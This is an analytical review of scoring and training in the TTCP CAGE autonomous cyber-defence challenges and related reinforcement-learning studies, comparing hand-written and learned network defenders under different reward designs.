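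### Blocking without unblocking

This may have happened to one of the simple defenders that the organizers supplied with the simulator. It blocks any neighbor on which it detects malicious activity and never lifts the block. When it detects none, it uses RemoveOtherSessions. The table gives the average scores that Hicks and colleagues measured over 1,000 episodes, with each loss as a share of the 9,000-point maximum.

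| Defenders on the drones | Average score | Share of maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hand-written (Canary) and 11 learned | −1,487.9 | 17% |
| Canary on every drone | −1,577.7 | 18% |
| PPO, with drones broadcasting their actions | −6,745.3 | 75% |
| PPO, with a revised observation and reward | −6,884.4 | 76% |
| Always RemoveOtherSessions | −7,396.8 | 82% |
| PPO, unmodified | −7,617.8 | 85% |
| RemoveOtherSessions, but RetakeControl on alert | −8,087.4 | 90% |
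| Always Sleep | −8,292.1 | 92% |
| RetakeControl on random drones | −8,309.7 | 92% |
| RemoveOtherSessions, but BlockTraffic on alert | −8,312.2 | 92% |

The blocking defender did no better than one that took no action during the attack. It lost 915 points more than the defender that used RemoveOtherSessions at every step. Some of that gap may come from the steps it used for blocking when it could have been removing an intruder from its own drone. It also lost about 225 points more than the retaking defender, which is a cleaner comparison because the two differ only in how they respond to an alert.

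Retaking on alert also did worse than ignoring alerts. One possible reason is that the simulator wrongly flags 15 percent of RetakeControl actions as attacks, so responding to alerts this way creates new false alarms.

The Challenge 2 formula would not have penalized blocking a healthy machine. Indiscriminate blocking scored poorly in Challenge 3, which suggests that the score works as its designers presumably intended, at least for this action.

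### How Canary defended the swarm

Hicks and colleagues wrote Canary by hand. Drones can broadcast a 16-bit message to their neighbors at every step, and each healthy Canary drone uses this message to announce its identity number. When the malware takes over a drone, its defender disappears and the announcements stop. The neighbors treat the silence as a sign of infection and broadcast the missing drone's number, and other drones pass the warning on.

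When a Canary drone has information that another drone is infected, it usually blocks that drone, tries to retake it in the next step, and lifts the block in the step after that. About 22 percent of the time, it tries to retake the drone without blocking it first. In the example above, S's user would lose about four messages to a two-step block, compared with 200 if A left the block in place for 100 steps.

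When no drone needs repair, Canary uses RemoveOtherSessions, which makes up just over 80 percent of its actions. CardiffUni similarly uses Remove on clean machines, but here the reason is clear. An intruder with limited access gains full control in the next step, and the simulator flags only half of the exploits, so a defender that waits for an alert will often be too late. Even on its own, the action saved about 900 points compared with sleeping.

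Canary also lifts blocks more often than it creates them. Hicks and colleagues attribute this to the malware, which puts blocks on healthy drones to disrupt communication. Removing these blocks earns points because it restores service to users.

As of July 2023, Canary led a preliminary leaderboard of twelve approaches from eight teams. TTCP lists no winner for this round. Hicks and colleagues report that hand-written defenders from several teams scored well above every learned entry, whereas neural networks had dominated Challenge 2.

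### Why the learned defenders struggled

An agent trained with unmodified PPO lost more points than the rule that always uses RemoveOtherSessions. Hicks and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the observation, which doesn't record what happened in earlier steps. A policy without memory therefore can't detect that a neighbor has stopped announcing itself.

They therefore gave the learned defenders a new observation that includes Canary's estimate of which neighbors need fixing. Trained together on all 18 drones, these defenders still lost more than four times as many points as Canary, so knowing which drones were infected was evidently not enough. The 18 defenders were all learning at once, so each faced teammates whose behavior kept changing.

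The score itself may have made learning harder. The penalty for a Restore is immediate, whereas a bad block in Challenge 3 causes occasional message losses over hundreds of steps, mixed in with losses caused by the malware and by 17 other defenders. Scoring actions by their effects measures harm better but gives a weaker training signal. None of the experiments separates this problem from the difficulty of training so many agents.

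Hicks and colleagues tested a smaller change to the reward. They removed the penalty for unroutable messages during training, because it depends on the drones' random movements, but kept it for evaluation. They present this as an improvement, but the average score fell from −6,770.5 to −6,884.4, although scores varied less from episode to episode. With only one result for each reward, the difference in averages could be due to chance in training, but it doesn't support the idea that noise from the penalty was limiting the defenders' performance.

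(The change would also be risky if the simulator confused the two kinds of failure. A defender that cut the last route between two users could then make their messages unroutable and escape the penalty. Hicks and colleagues modified the simulator to tell unroutable messages apart from blocked ones.)

The learned defenders did much better in mixed teams. Training began with one learner among 17 Canary drones and added more until there were 14, after which performance declined. The best team had 11 learners and seven Canary drones, and it beat the all-Canary team by about 90 points. The difference is nearly three times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance, although picking the best of several mixtures overstates it a little. The learners relied on Canary's warnings and trained alongside it, so both contributed to the result.

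### Could a defender tolerate a quiet attacker?

Hicks and colleagues describe no defender that exploited this score, though the scoring rule has some loopholes. Their only complaint about the reward concerns the unroutable messages.

The most obvious problem is that the defenders lose no points when an intruder controls 17 of the 18 drones but disrupts no messages. If it takes the last drone at step 100, they immediately lose 18 points for each of the 400 remaining steps, or 7,200 in total. A real operator would worry long before that, because a quiet intruder could be waiting for the moment when the network matters most.

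Leaving compromised drones alone would still be a poor strategy against the scripted malware. The malware keeps switching at random between spreading, flooding, blocking and intercepting, so a drone that does little harm now will probably do more within a few dozen steps. This is why the score can work without penalizing possession itself. If an attacker held drones for a long time without doing damage, the same score would give a defender in training no incentive to evict it.

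Canary doesn't show such tolerance. It tries to retake any drone that falls silent, regardless of what the malware on it is doing. But people wrote that rule, so it reflects their judgment rather than behavior learned from the score. A better test would train defenders against malware that stays quiet for most of an episode and see whether they leave it alone. This should be practical because the simulator's documentation, DST Group's *Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG)*, describes a setting that replaces the attacker in the drone scenario.

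The score also treats an intercepted message the same as a lost one. In the example above, letting the malware read two messages scored the same as blocking both. For a rescue team, a call for help that gets through is far better than one that doesn't, even if somebody listens in, while a military unit might prefer silence to giving away its position. Every message also has the same weight, regardless of sender or content. Challenge 4 partly removed this simplification by varying its penalties by zone and mission phase.

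A score based on harm to users can't penalize harm that the simulator doesn't model. RemoveOtherSessions, like Remove in Challenge 2, never disrupts legitimate work in the simulator, so an agent can use it constantly without penalty.

Canary's main weakness is that it relies on infected drones falling silent, so malware that kept broadcasting the old identity number could hide from it. This has more to do with the attacker than with the score, because the scripted malware never keeps broadcasting the old number. Hicks and colleagues expect real attackers to try to turn the protocol against the defenders, and they suggest training against an opponent that adapts.

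## Challenge 4: penalties for interrupting users' work

Challenge 4 kept the main idea of Challenge 3, that defenders lose points when users lose service, and applied it to an enterprise network. Actions still carry no penalty of their own, but a Restore makes a machine unavailable to its user for several steps, and the defenders lose points for each task that fails during that time. The size of the penalty depends on where the user works and which military mission is under way.

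The network supports a base station that coordinates drone patrols. According to TTCP, it has two deployed networks (A and B), each with a restricted zone and an operational zone, plus a headquarters and a contractor network used to control the drones. Four defenders each guard one deployed zone, and the fifth guards all three headquarters zones. Nobody defends the contractor network, where the attacker has a permanent foothold. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, with the numbers drawn at random, so a policy can't rely on a fixed best decoy for a particular server, as CardiffUni's rule could in Challenge 2.

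An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases. No mission has priority in Phase 1. Deployed network A has priority in Phase 2A, and deployed network B has priority in Phase 2B.

The simulated users matter much more than they did in Challenge 2. According to TTCP's *EnterpriseGreenAgent*, each user randomly chooses at each step to work locally, request a service from a server or do nothing. In a sample step in TTCP's *Agents*, a tutorial for entrants, 14 of 48 users worked locally, 15 requested a service and 19 did nothing, which is consistent with each action being equally likely.

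By default, a user's local task has a 1 percent chance of involving a phishing email, and any task has a 1 percent chance of setting off a false alarm. With 48 users, that makes about 80 phishing emails and 160 false alarms per episode. Each phishing email can give the attacker a new foothold, so the defenders can't win by evicting the attacker once.

### Penalties by zone and phase

The table gives the points the defenders lose for each event. The first number in each cell is the penalty for a user's failed local work, the second for a failed service request, and the third for what TTCP calls "red impact/access".

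| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor network | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted zone A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational zone A | 1 / 1 / 1 | **10 / 0 / 10** | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted zone B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational zone B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | **10 / 0 / 10** |

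The simulator adds up the penalties from all zones and gives all five defenders the same total. The defender of operational zone B therefore loses 10 points when a user in operational zone A can't work during mission A, even though that defender can do nothing about it.

TTCP doesn't specify whether a failed request counts under the user's zone or the server's. The sums below use the user's zone, because TTCP writes that users in mission-critical zones generate higher penalties, which suggests that reading.

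The third number is harder to interpret because TTCP's *BlueRewardMachine*, the reference page for the scoring code, lists the penalty without defining it. TTCP's instructions mention penalties when users access a compromised service and when the attacker chooses Impact, so "access" probably means a user connecting to a service that the attacker has taken over. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower penalty, for Impact on a critical operational service. Under either description, the defenders lose no points just because an attacker controls a machine.

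It is also unclear whether defenders lose points when Impact fails. In the instructions, the penalty depends on the attacker's choice of action, but according to the tutorial, Impact succeeds only on servers that run a specific operational service. In the tutorial's sample run, the attacker tries it on a user machine in the contractor network, where it can't succeed. If failed attempts counted, the defenders would lose 5 points for each one like this in Phase 1, on a network they can't protect.

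The penalties are not symmetric between the two mission phases. Restricted zone B has penalties of 1, 1 and 1 during mission A, while restricted zone A has 1, 3 and 3 during mission B. TTCP gives no reason for the difference, and its rules about which zones may communicate are exactly symmetric. The difference could be deliberate or a mistake in the table. Either way, a trained policy would have more reason to protect restricted zone A during mission B than restricted zone B during mission A.

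A ten-point penalty in the active operational zone was large for a good defender, which lost about 0.3 points per step. The entry that finished third in the competition, for example, scored −142.72, according to PUNCH Cyber's *PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions*. A placeholder defender averaged −18,386 in a sample evaluation in TTCP (2024), but that figure is rough because it covers only two episodes.

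### What a Restore costs

A Restore takes five steps, and TTCP gives a machine under restoration as an example of one on which a user can't work. Let *w* be the penalty for failed local work and *a* the penalty for a failed service request. The user tries each of these in one step out of three on average. If the machine is unavailable for all five steps, the expected loss is

5 × (*w*/3 + *a*/3) = (5/3)(*w* + *a*)

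If the user can still request services while the machine is down, *a* drops out. The table shows both versions next to the penalty for a single Impact.

| User machine in | Only local work fails | Requests fail too | One Impact in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active operational zone | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10 |
| Inactive operational zone | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Active restricted zone | 3.3 | 5.0 | 3 |
| Restricted zone in Phase 1 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 1 |
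| Headquarters | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3 |

In the active operational zone, a Restore loses more points on average than one Impact but fewer than two. Each Impact takes the attacker two steps, so restoring is worthwhile if it prevents about four steps of back-to-back Impacts. In an inactive operational zone, both penalties are a tenth as large, so the same threshold applies if only local work fails.

Impact works only on certain servers, but the attacker can degrade a user machine so that local work fails more often. Suppose this makes a fraction *q* of local tasks fail that would otherwise succeed. The defenders then lose *q* × *w*/3 per step, against 5 × *w*/3 for a Restore that stops only local work, so the Restore breaks even after 5/*q* steps, or ten steps if half the tasks fail. The penalty *w* cancels out, so the break-even time is the same for a user host in a quiet zone as for one in a critical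 zone. In Challenge 2, where every Restore carried the same penalty, it depended on the penalty the designers had set for each kind of machine.

Servers are different, because restoring one interrupts everyone who uses it. Suppose a server in a restricted zone receives two requests per step from users in that zone. In Phase 1, a Restore loses 30 points in failed requests (5 steps × 2 requests × 3 points). When the zone's mission is active, the same Restore loses only 10. For a similar server in the active operational zone, failed requests lose no points.

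That zero seems inconsistent with TTCP's list of priorities, which starts with keeping critical infrastructure in service. The designers may have reasoned that the operational zone is supposed to be cut off from the other zones during its mission, so there should be no requests that could fail. But users there may still request services from servers inside the zone. During the mission, when the zone matters most, the defenders lose points if those users can't do local work but not if they can't reach a server.

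The phases also make the end of Phase 1 a good time for maintenance. Restoring six user machines in operational zone A loses about 10 to 20 points then, compared with about 100 in Phase 2A. A defender that cleaned the zone just before the mission started could save more than half as many points as the third-placed entry lost in an entire episode. A sensible administrator would also do this. The standard observation includes the current phase but no step count, so a policy without memory or a counter can't predict when the phase will change.

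The new scoring still treats busy and idle laptops in the same zone alike. All users follow the same random rule, and a user's action in one step doesn't affect the next, so a defender gains nothing by waiting for someone to finish work.

### Which zones a defender can cut off for free

A defender can block traffic between its own zone and another in a single step. As in Challenge 3, the defenders lose points only for user requests that fail as a result. Users request only connections that TTCP's communication policy permits in the current phase, so the defenders lose no points for blocking any other connection.

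During mission A, operational zone A may not communicate with any other zone, and restricted zone A may communicate only with the headquarters. Each defender's observation shows which connections the policy forbids and which ones the firewall currently blocks, so the defender can block any forbidden connections that are still open.

The penalties for the other blocks vary a lot. A rough estimate can assume that every zone has six users, who spread their requests evenly over the permitted destinations, with the headquarters counted as one destination. Each zone then makes two requests per step.

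| Blocked connection | Phase | Points lost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor network and restricted zone A | 1 | 3.0 |
| Contractor network and restricted zone A | 2A | 0 |
| Contractor network and restricted zone B | 2A | 0.4 |
| Contractor network and restricted zone A | 2B | 1.2 |
| Operational zone A and all other zones | 2A | 0 |

In the first row, an average of 0.4 requests per step from contractor users fail, at 5 points each, and a third of a request per step from restricted zone A fails, at 3 points each. The block cuts one of the attacker's main routes into the deployed network, but within 48 steps it loses more points than the third-placed entry lost in 500. A short block during an attack could still be worthwhile, but leaving it in place would lose far too many points.

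The blocks in the third and fourth rows are equivalent, but the one in Phase 2B incurs three times the penalty because the tables are uneven.

The contractor network's penalties fall to zero in both mission phases, so defenders lose fewer points for isolating the attacker's permanent base. But the drones are also controlled through that network, and an owner running a drone mission would presumably care if the drones' controllers lost their connection to headquarters. The defenders lose no points when the controllers' own requests fail, and are penalized for the lost connection only when headquarters users try to reach the contractor network.

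The penalty for failed requests gives defenders a reason to block sparingly. Retraining the defenders without it and counting their blocks would show how much it reduces blocking.

Blocking traffic alone can't keep attackers out of a zone, even where it carries no penalty. Six users in an isolated zone together open about one phishing email every 50 steps, and each email can give an attacker access from inside the zone.

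### Actions that take time instead of points

Decoys, Remove and Analyse still carry no penalty in Challenge 4, but they take up more of the defender's time than in Challenge 2, where every action took one step. The defender can't cancel an action and has to wait for it to finish before starting another.

| Defender's action | Steps | Attacker's action | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Scan a machine's services quickly | 1 |
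| Analyse | 2 | Scan them quietly | 3 |
| Decoy | 2 | Check for decoys | 2 |
| Remove | 3 | Exploit | 4 |
| Restore | 5 | Escalate, degrade or Impact | 2 each |

(These are the official durations, but the tutorial's sample run doesn't match them. There, a quiet scan takes five steps, an exploit three and an escalation one. The two may describe different versions of the code.)

A Remove that starts as soon as the attacker has broken in takes one step longer than the attacker needs to escalate. If Remove still fails against privileged access, as it did in Challenge 2, it will be too late against an attacker that escalates immediately. The standard attacker usually takes longer, because it picks one of the machines it knows about at random for each new action and so may leave a machine alone for a while after breaking in.

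CardiffUni's policy used Remove on a clean machine for more than half of its Challenge 2 actions. In Challenge 4, each of these actions would occupy a defender for three steps. This matters most at the headquarters, where one defender may have to look after up to 48 machines. In a quiet zone, using Remove this way would still lose no points, so the longer duration discourages it only when the defender has something better to do.

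Challenge 4 also changed how decoys work. The simulator picks the type of fake service at random, so the defender can no longer choose the one the attacker is most likely to target, and a decoy can't run in place of a real service. The attacker can also check whether a service is fake. According to TTCP, this check misses half of all decoys and wrongly flags a real service one time in ten.

The check saves the attacker little time. An attacker that tries to exploit a decoy without checking spends four steps on an exploit that fails. An attacker that checks first spends two steps, then still tries the exploit half the time, so it also loses 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 steps on average. The defender spends two steps planting the decoy, half of what the attacker loses, and this same ratio made decoys attractive in Challenge 2. The check helps more if the attacker remembers the result and avoids that service.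 Random networks also prevent the defender from relying on one proven spot for its decoys.

Decoys also still serve as alarms. Singh and colleagues gave their defenders the address of the machine that had contacted the decoy, so the contact both warns of the attack and identifies a second compromised machine.

### A fixed rule against trained defenders

*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, states that the organizers designed Challenge 4 specifically to test multi-agent reinforcement learning. A rule that used no learning took third and fourth place.

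PUNCH Cyber's defenders follow the same rule in every zone. Each defender uses Analyse on its machines in turn and restores a machine if Analyse reveals a file that looks malicious. It doesn't use decoys, Remove or traffic blocks. The team submitted two versions of this rule and a neural network trained with PPO.

| PUNCH Cyber's entry | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse and restore, version 1 | −142.72 | 3rd |
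| Analyse and restore, version 2 | −167.25 | 4th |
| Trained PPO policy | −1,113.1 | Would have been 11th |

The two versions of the rule follow the same loop, but their scores differ by 24.5 points. This gap is almost four times the standard error that Rice and colleagues estimated for one defender's average, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Some detail of the implementation may matter.

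The rule did surprisingly well for how slow it is. Analyse takes two steps and an average zone has about ten machines, so one round takes at least 20 steps, or about 60 at the headquarters, which has three zones. An intruder there could go unnoticed for a long time. But the attacker spreads its actions over many machines, and the defenders lose nothing until it does damage, so slow but reliable detection was apparently good enough.

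Analysing first also avoids needless Restores. If the defenders restored a machine after each of the 160 or so false alarms in an episode, they would lose at least 270 points, nearly twice what the third-placed entry lost in total. The scoring seems to have worked as intended here. A real administrator would recognize the rule that earned a high score, but would probably start with the machines that had raised an alert.

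PUNCH Cyber had to work around a gap in the simulator to build the rule. The standard observation leaves out the results of Analyse, so a defender that relies on it can spend two steps analysing a machine and learn nothing. For the first version of the rule, PUNCH Cyber passed the simulator's more detailed output, which includes the results, to the defender along with its list of actions. For the second, it added the results to the observation.

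TTCP could remove an entry from the leaderboard for exploiting a mechanism for an unfair advantage, but this would almost certainly not count. TTCP's submission template lets every team put its own code between the simulator and the defender, and the results came from an action that is supposed to provide them. The rule seems meant for cases like a dishonest team telling its defender where the attacker really was, which might have been possible because the team's code receives the simulator itself.

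PUNCH Cyber also found that in the standard setup, the same number can stand for different actions for different defenders, because the simulator pads the shorter action lists to the length of the longest. Action 16, for example, is Monitor for four of the defenders and an Analyse for the fifth. This seriously handicaps a single policy shared by all five. TTCP's debugging phase before the competition evidently didn't remove every such obstacle, at least from the default tools.

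The missing results may also explain why other trained defenders often kept analysing machines on which the attacker already had root access. Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues reported this behavior in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense* and consider it a poor response to the threat. They trained defenders with several algorithms and recorded which action they chose most often at each stage of an attack. The defenders otherwise tended to choose milder actions, such as Analyse or a decoy, before a break-in and more decisive ones afterwards.

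Rigoni and colleagues' defenders probably couldn't see what Analyse found, since their observations were exactly the size of the standard format, with 92 numbers for most defenders and 210 for the one at headquarters. The team had also disabled Sleep to make the policies easier to interpret, so a defender with nothing useful to do had to pick another action, and Analyse was harmless. This habit of choosing Analyse looks a lot like CardiffUni's useless Removes in Challenge 2, and a count of actions would again make it look like diligent investigation.

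(Their results are also less tidy than this summary suggests. They found no consistent relationship between what the attacker did and how the defenders reacted.)

Giving a learned policy the analysis results isn't enough, though. PUNCH Cyber's PPO policy had both those results and a fix for the action numbers, but it still lost almost eight times as many points as the simple rule.

Singh and colleagues did better by splitting the defenders' job among three policies, one for investigating (Analyse and decoys), one for recovery (Remove and Restore) and one for controlling traffic. A master policy chooses which of the three acts next. They also added signs of compromise to the observation, including malicious files, and a memory of past alerts. In the best version, hand-written rules choose among the three policies, and only those three are trained. This version scored −129.53, which they attribute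 to recovering machines before attacks could escalate.

Replacing the master policy's few expert rules with a learned policy lowered the score by around 50 points to about −182, close to that of an ordinary team of PPO defenders. The learned master trained three to five times faster than the ordinary team, however. These scores may not come from the official evaluation, so the 13-point lead over PUNCH Cyber's rule is uncertain.

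The two best-documented strong defenders relied on people to decide when to investigate and when to repair. Their behavior is therefore limited evidence about the scoring, as was the case with Canary in Challenge 3.

Each defender loses points for the other four's mistakes as well as its own, and Rigoni and colleagues tested whether this shared penalty caused the learners' difficulties. Training got worse when they gave each defender only the penalties from its own zones, and also when they mixed individual and shared penalties. They suggest that defenders with few responsibilities received too little feedback to learn from. Messages between the defenders brought no lasting benefit either.

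### Where the remaining points went

Most of the leading defenders' remaining losses probably came from users' failed work rather than from Impact. According to TTCP's tutorial, most of the reward comes from how the defenders' actions or inaction affect users while attackers are present. This describes how the score was designed and is not a measurement of any particular entry.

A rough estimate also suggests that repairs alone, without a single Impact, could explain a loss close to the 143 points of PUNCH Cyber's better entry. If each of the 80 or so phishing emails in an episode led to one Restore at the lowest penalty of 1.7 points, the defender would lose about 133 points from downtime alone. The close match is partly luck, because some of those emails reach the undefended contractor network, not every email produces a new intrusion, and a Restore in the active operational zone loses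 ten times as much.

A defender near the top of the leaderboard would then gain more from repairing machines at a better time, or with a less disruptive action, than from stopping more attacks. Counting useful and wasted Restores separately would help identify this waste. It can't be identified from the total score, because the defender loses the same number of points whether a user's task fails during a needless Restore or because of the attacker.

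## Training Challenge 2 defenders on a different reward

Researchers can find out how much of a defender's behavior comes from its penalties by training defenders on different penalties and comparing the results. Bates and colleagues did this for the Challenge 2 network in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. *Less is more?* (2025) had already compared two simple rewards with a typical detailed one, but only in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator.

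Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards produce better defenders. Some of their results support this, but the defenders they trained on the official penalties scored far worse than the competition's leading entries, so the comparison is weak evidence that the penalties themselves caused the poor performance.

### Three sparse rewards and the standard one

A dense reward, such as the Challenge 2 formula, scores many states and actions, while a sparse reward scores only one or two outcomes. Bates and colleagues compared three sparse rewards with the standard reward.

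| Reward | What the defender receives at each step |
|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above |
| Standard | The official Challenge 2 penalties |

(The sparse positive reward must make an exception for User0, which the attacker always holds, or no defender could ever earn it.)

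None of the sparse rewards penalizes the defender for using Restore. The sparse positive reward also gives the defender zero for a step whether it has lost one user host or the whole network.

A defender can earn the sparse positive reward in almost every step, despite the reward's name, because each episode starts with a clean network. Bates and colleagues think this is a large part of why the reward works. With the sparse negative reward, the defender gets less feedback as it improves, because the attacker reaches the operational server less often.

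The experiments ran in MiniCAGE, the fast version of the Challenge 2 simulator, with B-line as the only attacker. For each reward, Bates and colleagues trained 25 defenders from scratch for 2.5 million steps each, using PPO with default training settings. They then tested the defenders over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

### Machines taken and cleaned within one step

The four rewards use different scales, so their totals can't be compared directly. Bates and colleagues therefore judged all the defenders by what they call a ground-truth score. At each step, they counted the compromised machines twice, once during the step and once at its end, and took the larger number:

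score at step *t* = max(machines compromised during the step, machines compromised at its end)

A lower score is better. Counting during the step matters because the simulator calculates the standard reward only after both sides have acted.

Suppose B-line holds only User0 and then gains full control of an enterprise server, but the defender restores the server in the same step. The attacker ends the step holding only User0, so the standard reward is −1, which is the penalty for the Restore. A defender that restored the same server for no reason would also get −1. The ground-truth score is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

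The difference matters to a network's owner, since an intruder may need only a moment to copy a password file. Bates and colleagues can count such intrusions because they can see the simulator's full state. They note that nobody defending a real network would have this information, so they propose using the score to design and test defenders.

The name "ground truth" is slightly misleading, because this score also reflects a choice about what matters. It counts a compromised laptop and a compromised operational server equally, and adds nothing for Impact. It also leaves out the disruption from Restore, so a defender could reset a machine at every step without making its score worse.

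These choices also favor the sparse positive reward, which, like the test, depends on whether machines are compromised and does not penalize actions. The standard reward trains a defender to weigh intrusions against the penalty for using Restore, but the test does not count that penalty.

### Fewer lost servers, but more Impacts

The table gives the main MiniCAGE results. The worst-case column is the average score in the worst 5 percent of the test results.

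| Training reward | Compromised machines | 95 percent interval | Worst case | Variation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 1.24 to 1.34 | 3.11 | 0.46 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 1.23 to 1.48 | 2.93 | 0.47 |
| Standard | 1.41 | 1.31 to 1.51 | 2.02 | 0.31 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 2.66 to 2.87 | 3.64 | 0.19 |

The sparse positive defenders lost the fewest machines on average. The counts probably include User0, which no defender can avoid losing, because even the best results are close to 1. If so, the sparse positive defenders lost an average of 0.29 machines besides User0, compared with 0.41 under the standard reward. That is a reduction of almost 30 percent, compared with 9 percent when User0 is counted.

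The intervals for these two rewards overlap between 1.31 and 1.34. Two averages can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap slightly, so an interval for the difference is a better test. If the errors are independent, the difference is 0.12 ± 0.11, which is barely significant by the usual standard and probably wouldn't be significant after correcting for comparing several rewards. The sparse positive-negative reward has no clear advantage over the standard one, as the difference is 0.06 ± 0.16.

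Bates and colleagues repeated the experiment with DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. The sparse positive defenders again did slightly better than the standard ones, with 1.48 compromised machines against 1.57. This difference is also only just significant, but it is more believable because it appeared with two quite different algorithms.

In the worst 5 percent of results, however, the sparse positive defenders lost an average of 3.11 machines, more than 1.5 times as many as the standard defenders.

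The measure of variation across runs was also higher, but it is hard to interpret. Bates and colleagues divide the training results by their standard deviation to compare rewards on different scales. If they used the standard deviation of the same 25 runs, the division would remove most of the information about how far apart the runs were. The sparse positive defenders did improve more smoothly during training, but the sparse negative defenders, which were by far the worst, improved most smoothly.

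In a summary for the conference, Bates and colleagues write that the simplest sparse rewards consistently produced more effective, lower-risk and more reproducible defenders, and that this advantage grows with the size and realism of the environment. The worst-case results in MiniCAGE contradict the claim about risk. The advantage was also much smaller in MiniCAGE than in Yawning Titan, although MiniCAGE is the more realistic of their two simulators.

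The defenders' behavior differed more than their scores did. The next table gives average counts for a 100-step episode. A foothold here means the attacker gained privileged access to a machine.

| Event | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
| Footholds on the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
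| Footholds on enterprise servers | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| Footholds on user hosts | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |
| Restores | 66.33 | 75.18 | 28.60 | 85.58 |
| Removes | 15.39 | 10.63 | 14.29 | 3.34 |
| Decoys | 7.51 | 7.15 | 15.58 | 5.73 |

The sparse positive defenders mostly confined the attacker to the user hosts, where it gained more than 90 percent of its footholds. Most network owners would rather have an intruder on employees' laptops than on servers. The standard defenders allowed about 30 footholds per episode on the servers, 18 times as many as the sparse positive defenders did.

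But the sparse positive defenders also allowed about nine times as many Impacts, roughly one for every three or four episodes. (Bates and colleagues give slightly different counts in the main text, 0.24 Impacts against 0.02.) An Impact disrupts the operational server, and only that stops the factory. An owner might reasonably accept 30 brief footholds on servers to avoid one Impact, depending on what else those servers held.

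Defenders that were not penalized for using Restore used it less than the standard defenders, which Bates and colleagues find surprising. They still used it heavily, 66 times in 100 steps. Resetting machines this often would badly disrupt the people using them, especially as almost 63 of the Restores were on the five user hosts.

CardiffUni's winning defender must have used Restore far less. It lost about 14 points to B-line in 100 steps, and each Restore deducts a point, so it can't have averaged more than about 14 Restores per 100 steps. The sparse positive defenders look like light users of Restore only in comparison with the standard defenders, which performed poorly.

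### What the defenders would have scored in the competition

To compare these defenders with the competition entries, the table applies the official penalties to the event counts, assuming that each foothold lasted until the end of exactly one step. The last two rows give the losses that Bates and colleagues calculated by running their defenders under the standard reward, converted from points per step to points per episode.

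| Points lost in 100 steps | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts, at 10 each | 2.8 | 25.6 | 0.3 |
| Operational server footholds, at 1 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| Enterprise server footholds, at 1 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 21.8 |
| User host footholds, at 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Restores, at 1 | 66.3 | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| Total from the counts | 72.8 | 109.7 | 116.2 |
| Reported mean | 137 | 101 | 99 |
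| Reported median | 97 | 96 | 109 |

The totals don't match the reported means. For the standard defenders, the difference could come from machines that the attacker gained and lost within one step, which the standard reward doesn't penalize. The two figures would agree if this happened to 17 of the roughly 30 server footholds.

The sparse positive result is harder to explain. If the ground-truth score includes User0, the attacker held at most 0.29 other machines on average, or 29 machine-steps per episode. Even if all those machines were servers, the total loss would be under 100 points, well short of 137. The penalty for Impact might have continued after the attack, or the event counts might come from a different set of test runs. Bates and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

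Under the official penalties, the sparse positive defenders had a slightly better median score than the standard defenders but a clearly worse mean. The large gap between their median and mean suggests that a minority of very bad results raised their average loss, which fits their poor worst-case score.

Whichever figures are right, all of these defenders would have done much worse than the leading entries, which lost about 11 to 14 points to B-line in 100 steps. Under the same penalties, the standard defenders lost about 99 points, six times as many as CardiffUni's defender lost after Bates and colleagues retrained it for their 2023 study. The organizers' PPO baseline also did better than the standard defenders, losing about 30.

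MiniCAGE probably doesn't explain the gap. Emerson and colleagues found that scripted defenders scored about the same in it as in the original. A poor choice of decoy type can't explain the gap either, because MiniCAGE picks the type automatically.

### A bad reward or bad training?

A reward can lead to poor behavior in two ways. The best policy under that reward may itself be undesirable, in which case better training makes the behavior worse. Or the best policy may be fine, but the training algorithm fails to find it. The standard defenders in this study had not found the best policy, because they lost far more points than defenders trained on the same reward in the competition.

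The large number of server footholds also seems to be a result of poor training. Under the standard penalties, a privileged foothold on a server always loses at least one point, either because the attacker still has it at the end of the step or because the defender used Restore to end it. CardiffUni's retrained defender lost only 16 points per episode, so it can't have averaged more than about 16 such footholds. The standard defenders in the new study had 30. (This assumes that each foothold triggered its penalty, and the older simulator sometimes failed to apply it.)

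The true figure for CardiffUni's defender is probably much lower than 16, since some of its losses must have come from other causes. It might still be higher than the sparse positive defenders' 1.6. Running CardiffUni's defender in MiniCAGE and calculating its ground-truth score would show whether the sparse positive defenders have any advantage over a well-trained competitor.

The Impact counts are even clearer evidence that training was the problem. Defenders trained on the sparse positive reward, which has no separate penalty for Impact, allowed 0.28 Impacts per episode. Those trained on the sparse positive-negative reward, which adds that penalty, allowed 2.56. Those trained on a reward that penalizes only Impact allowed 4.93. The best policy under that last reward would keep Impacts as low as possible, so these defenders hadn't learned it.

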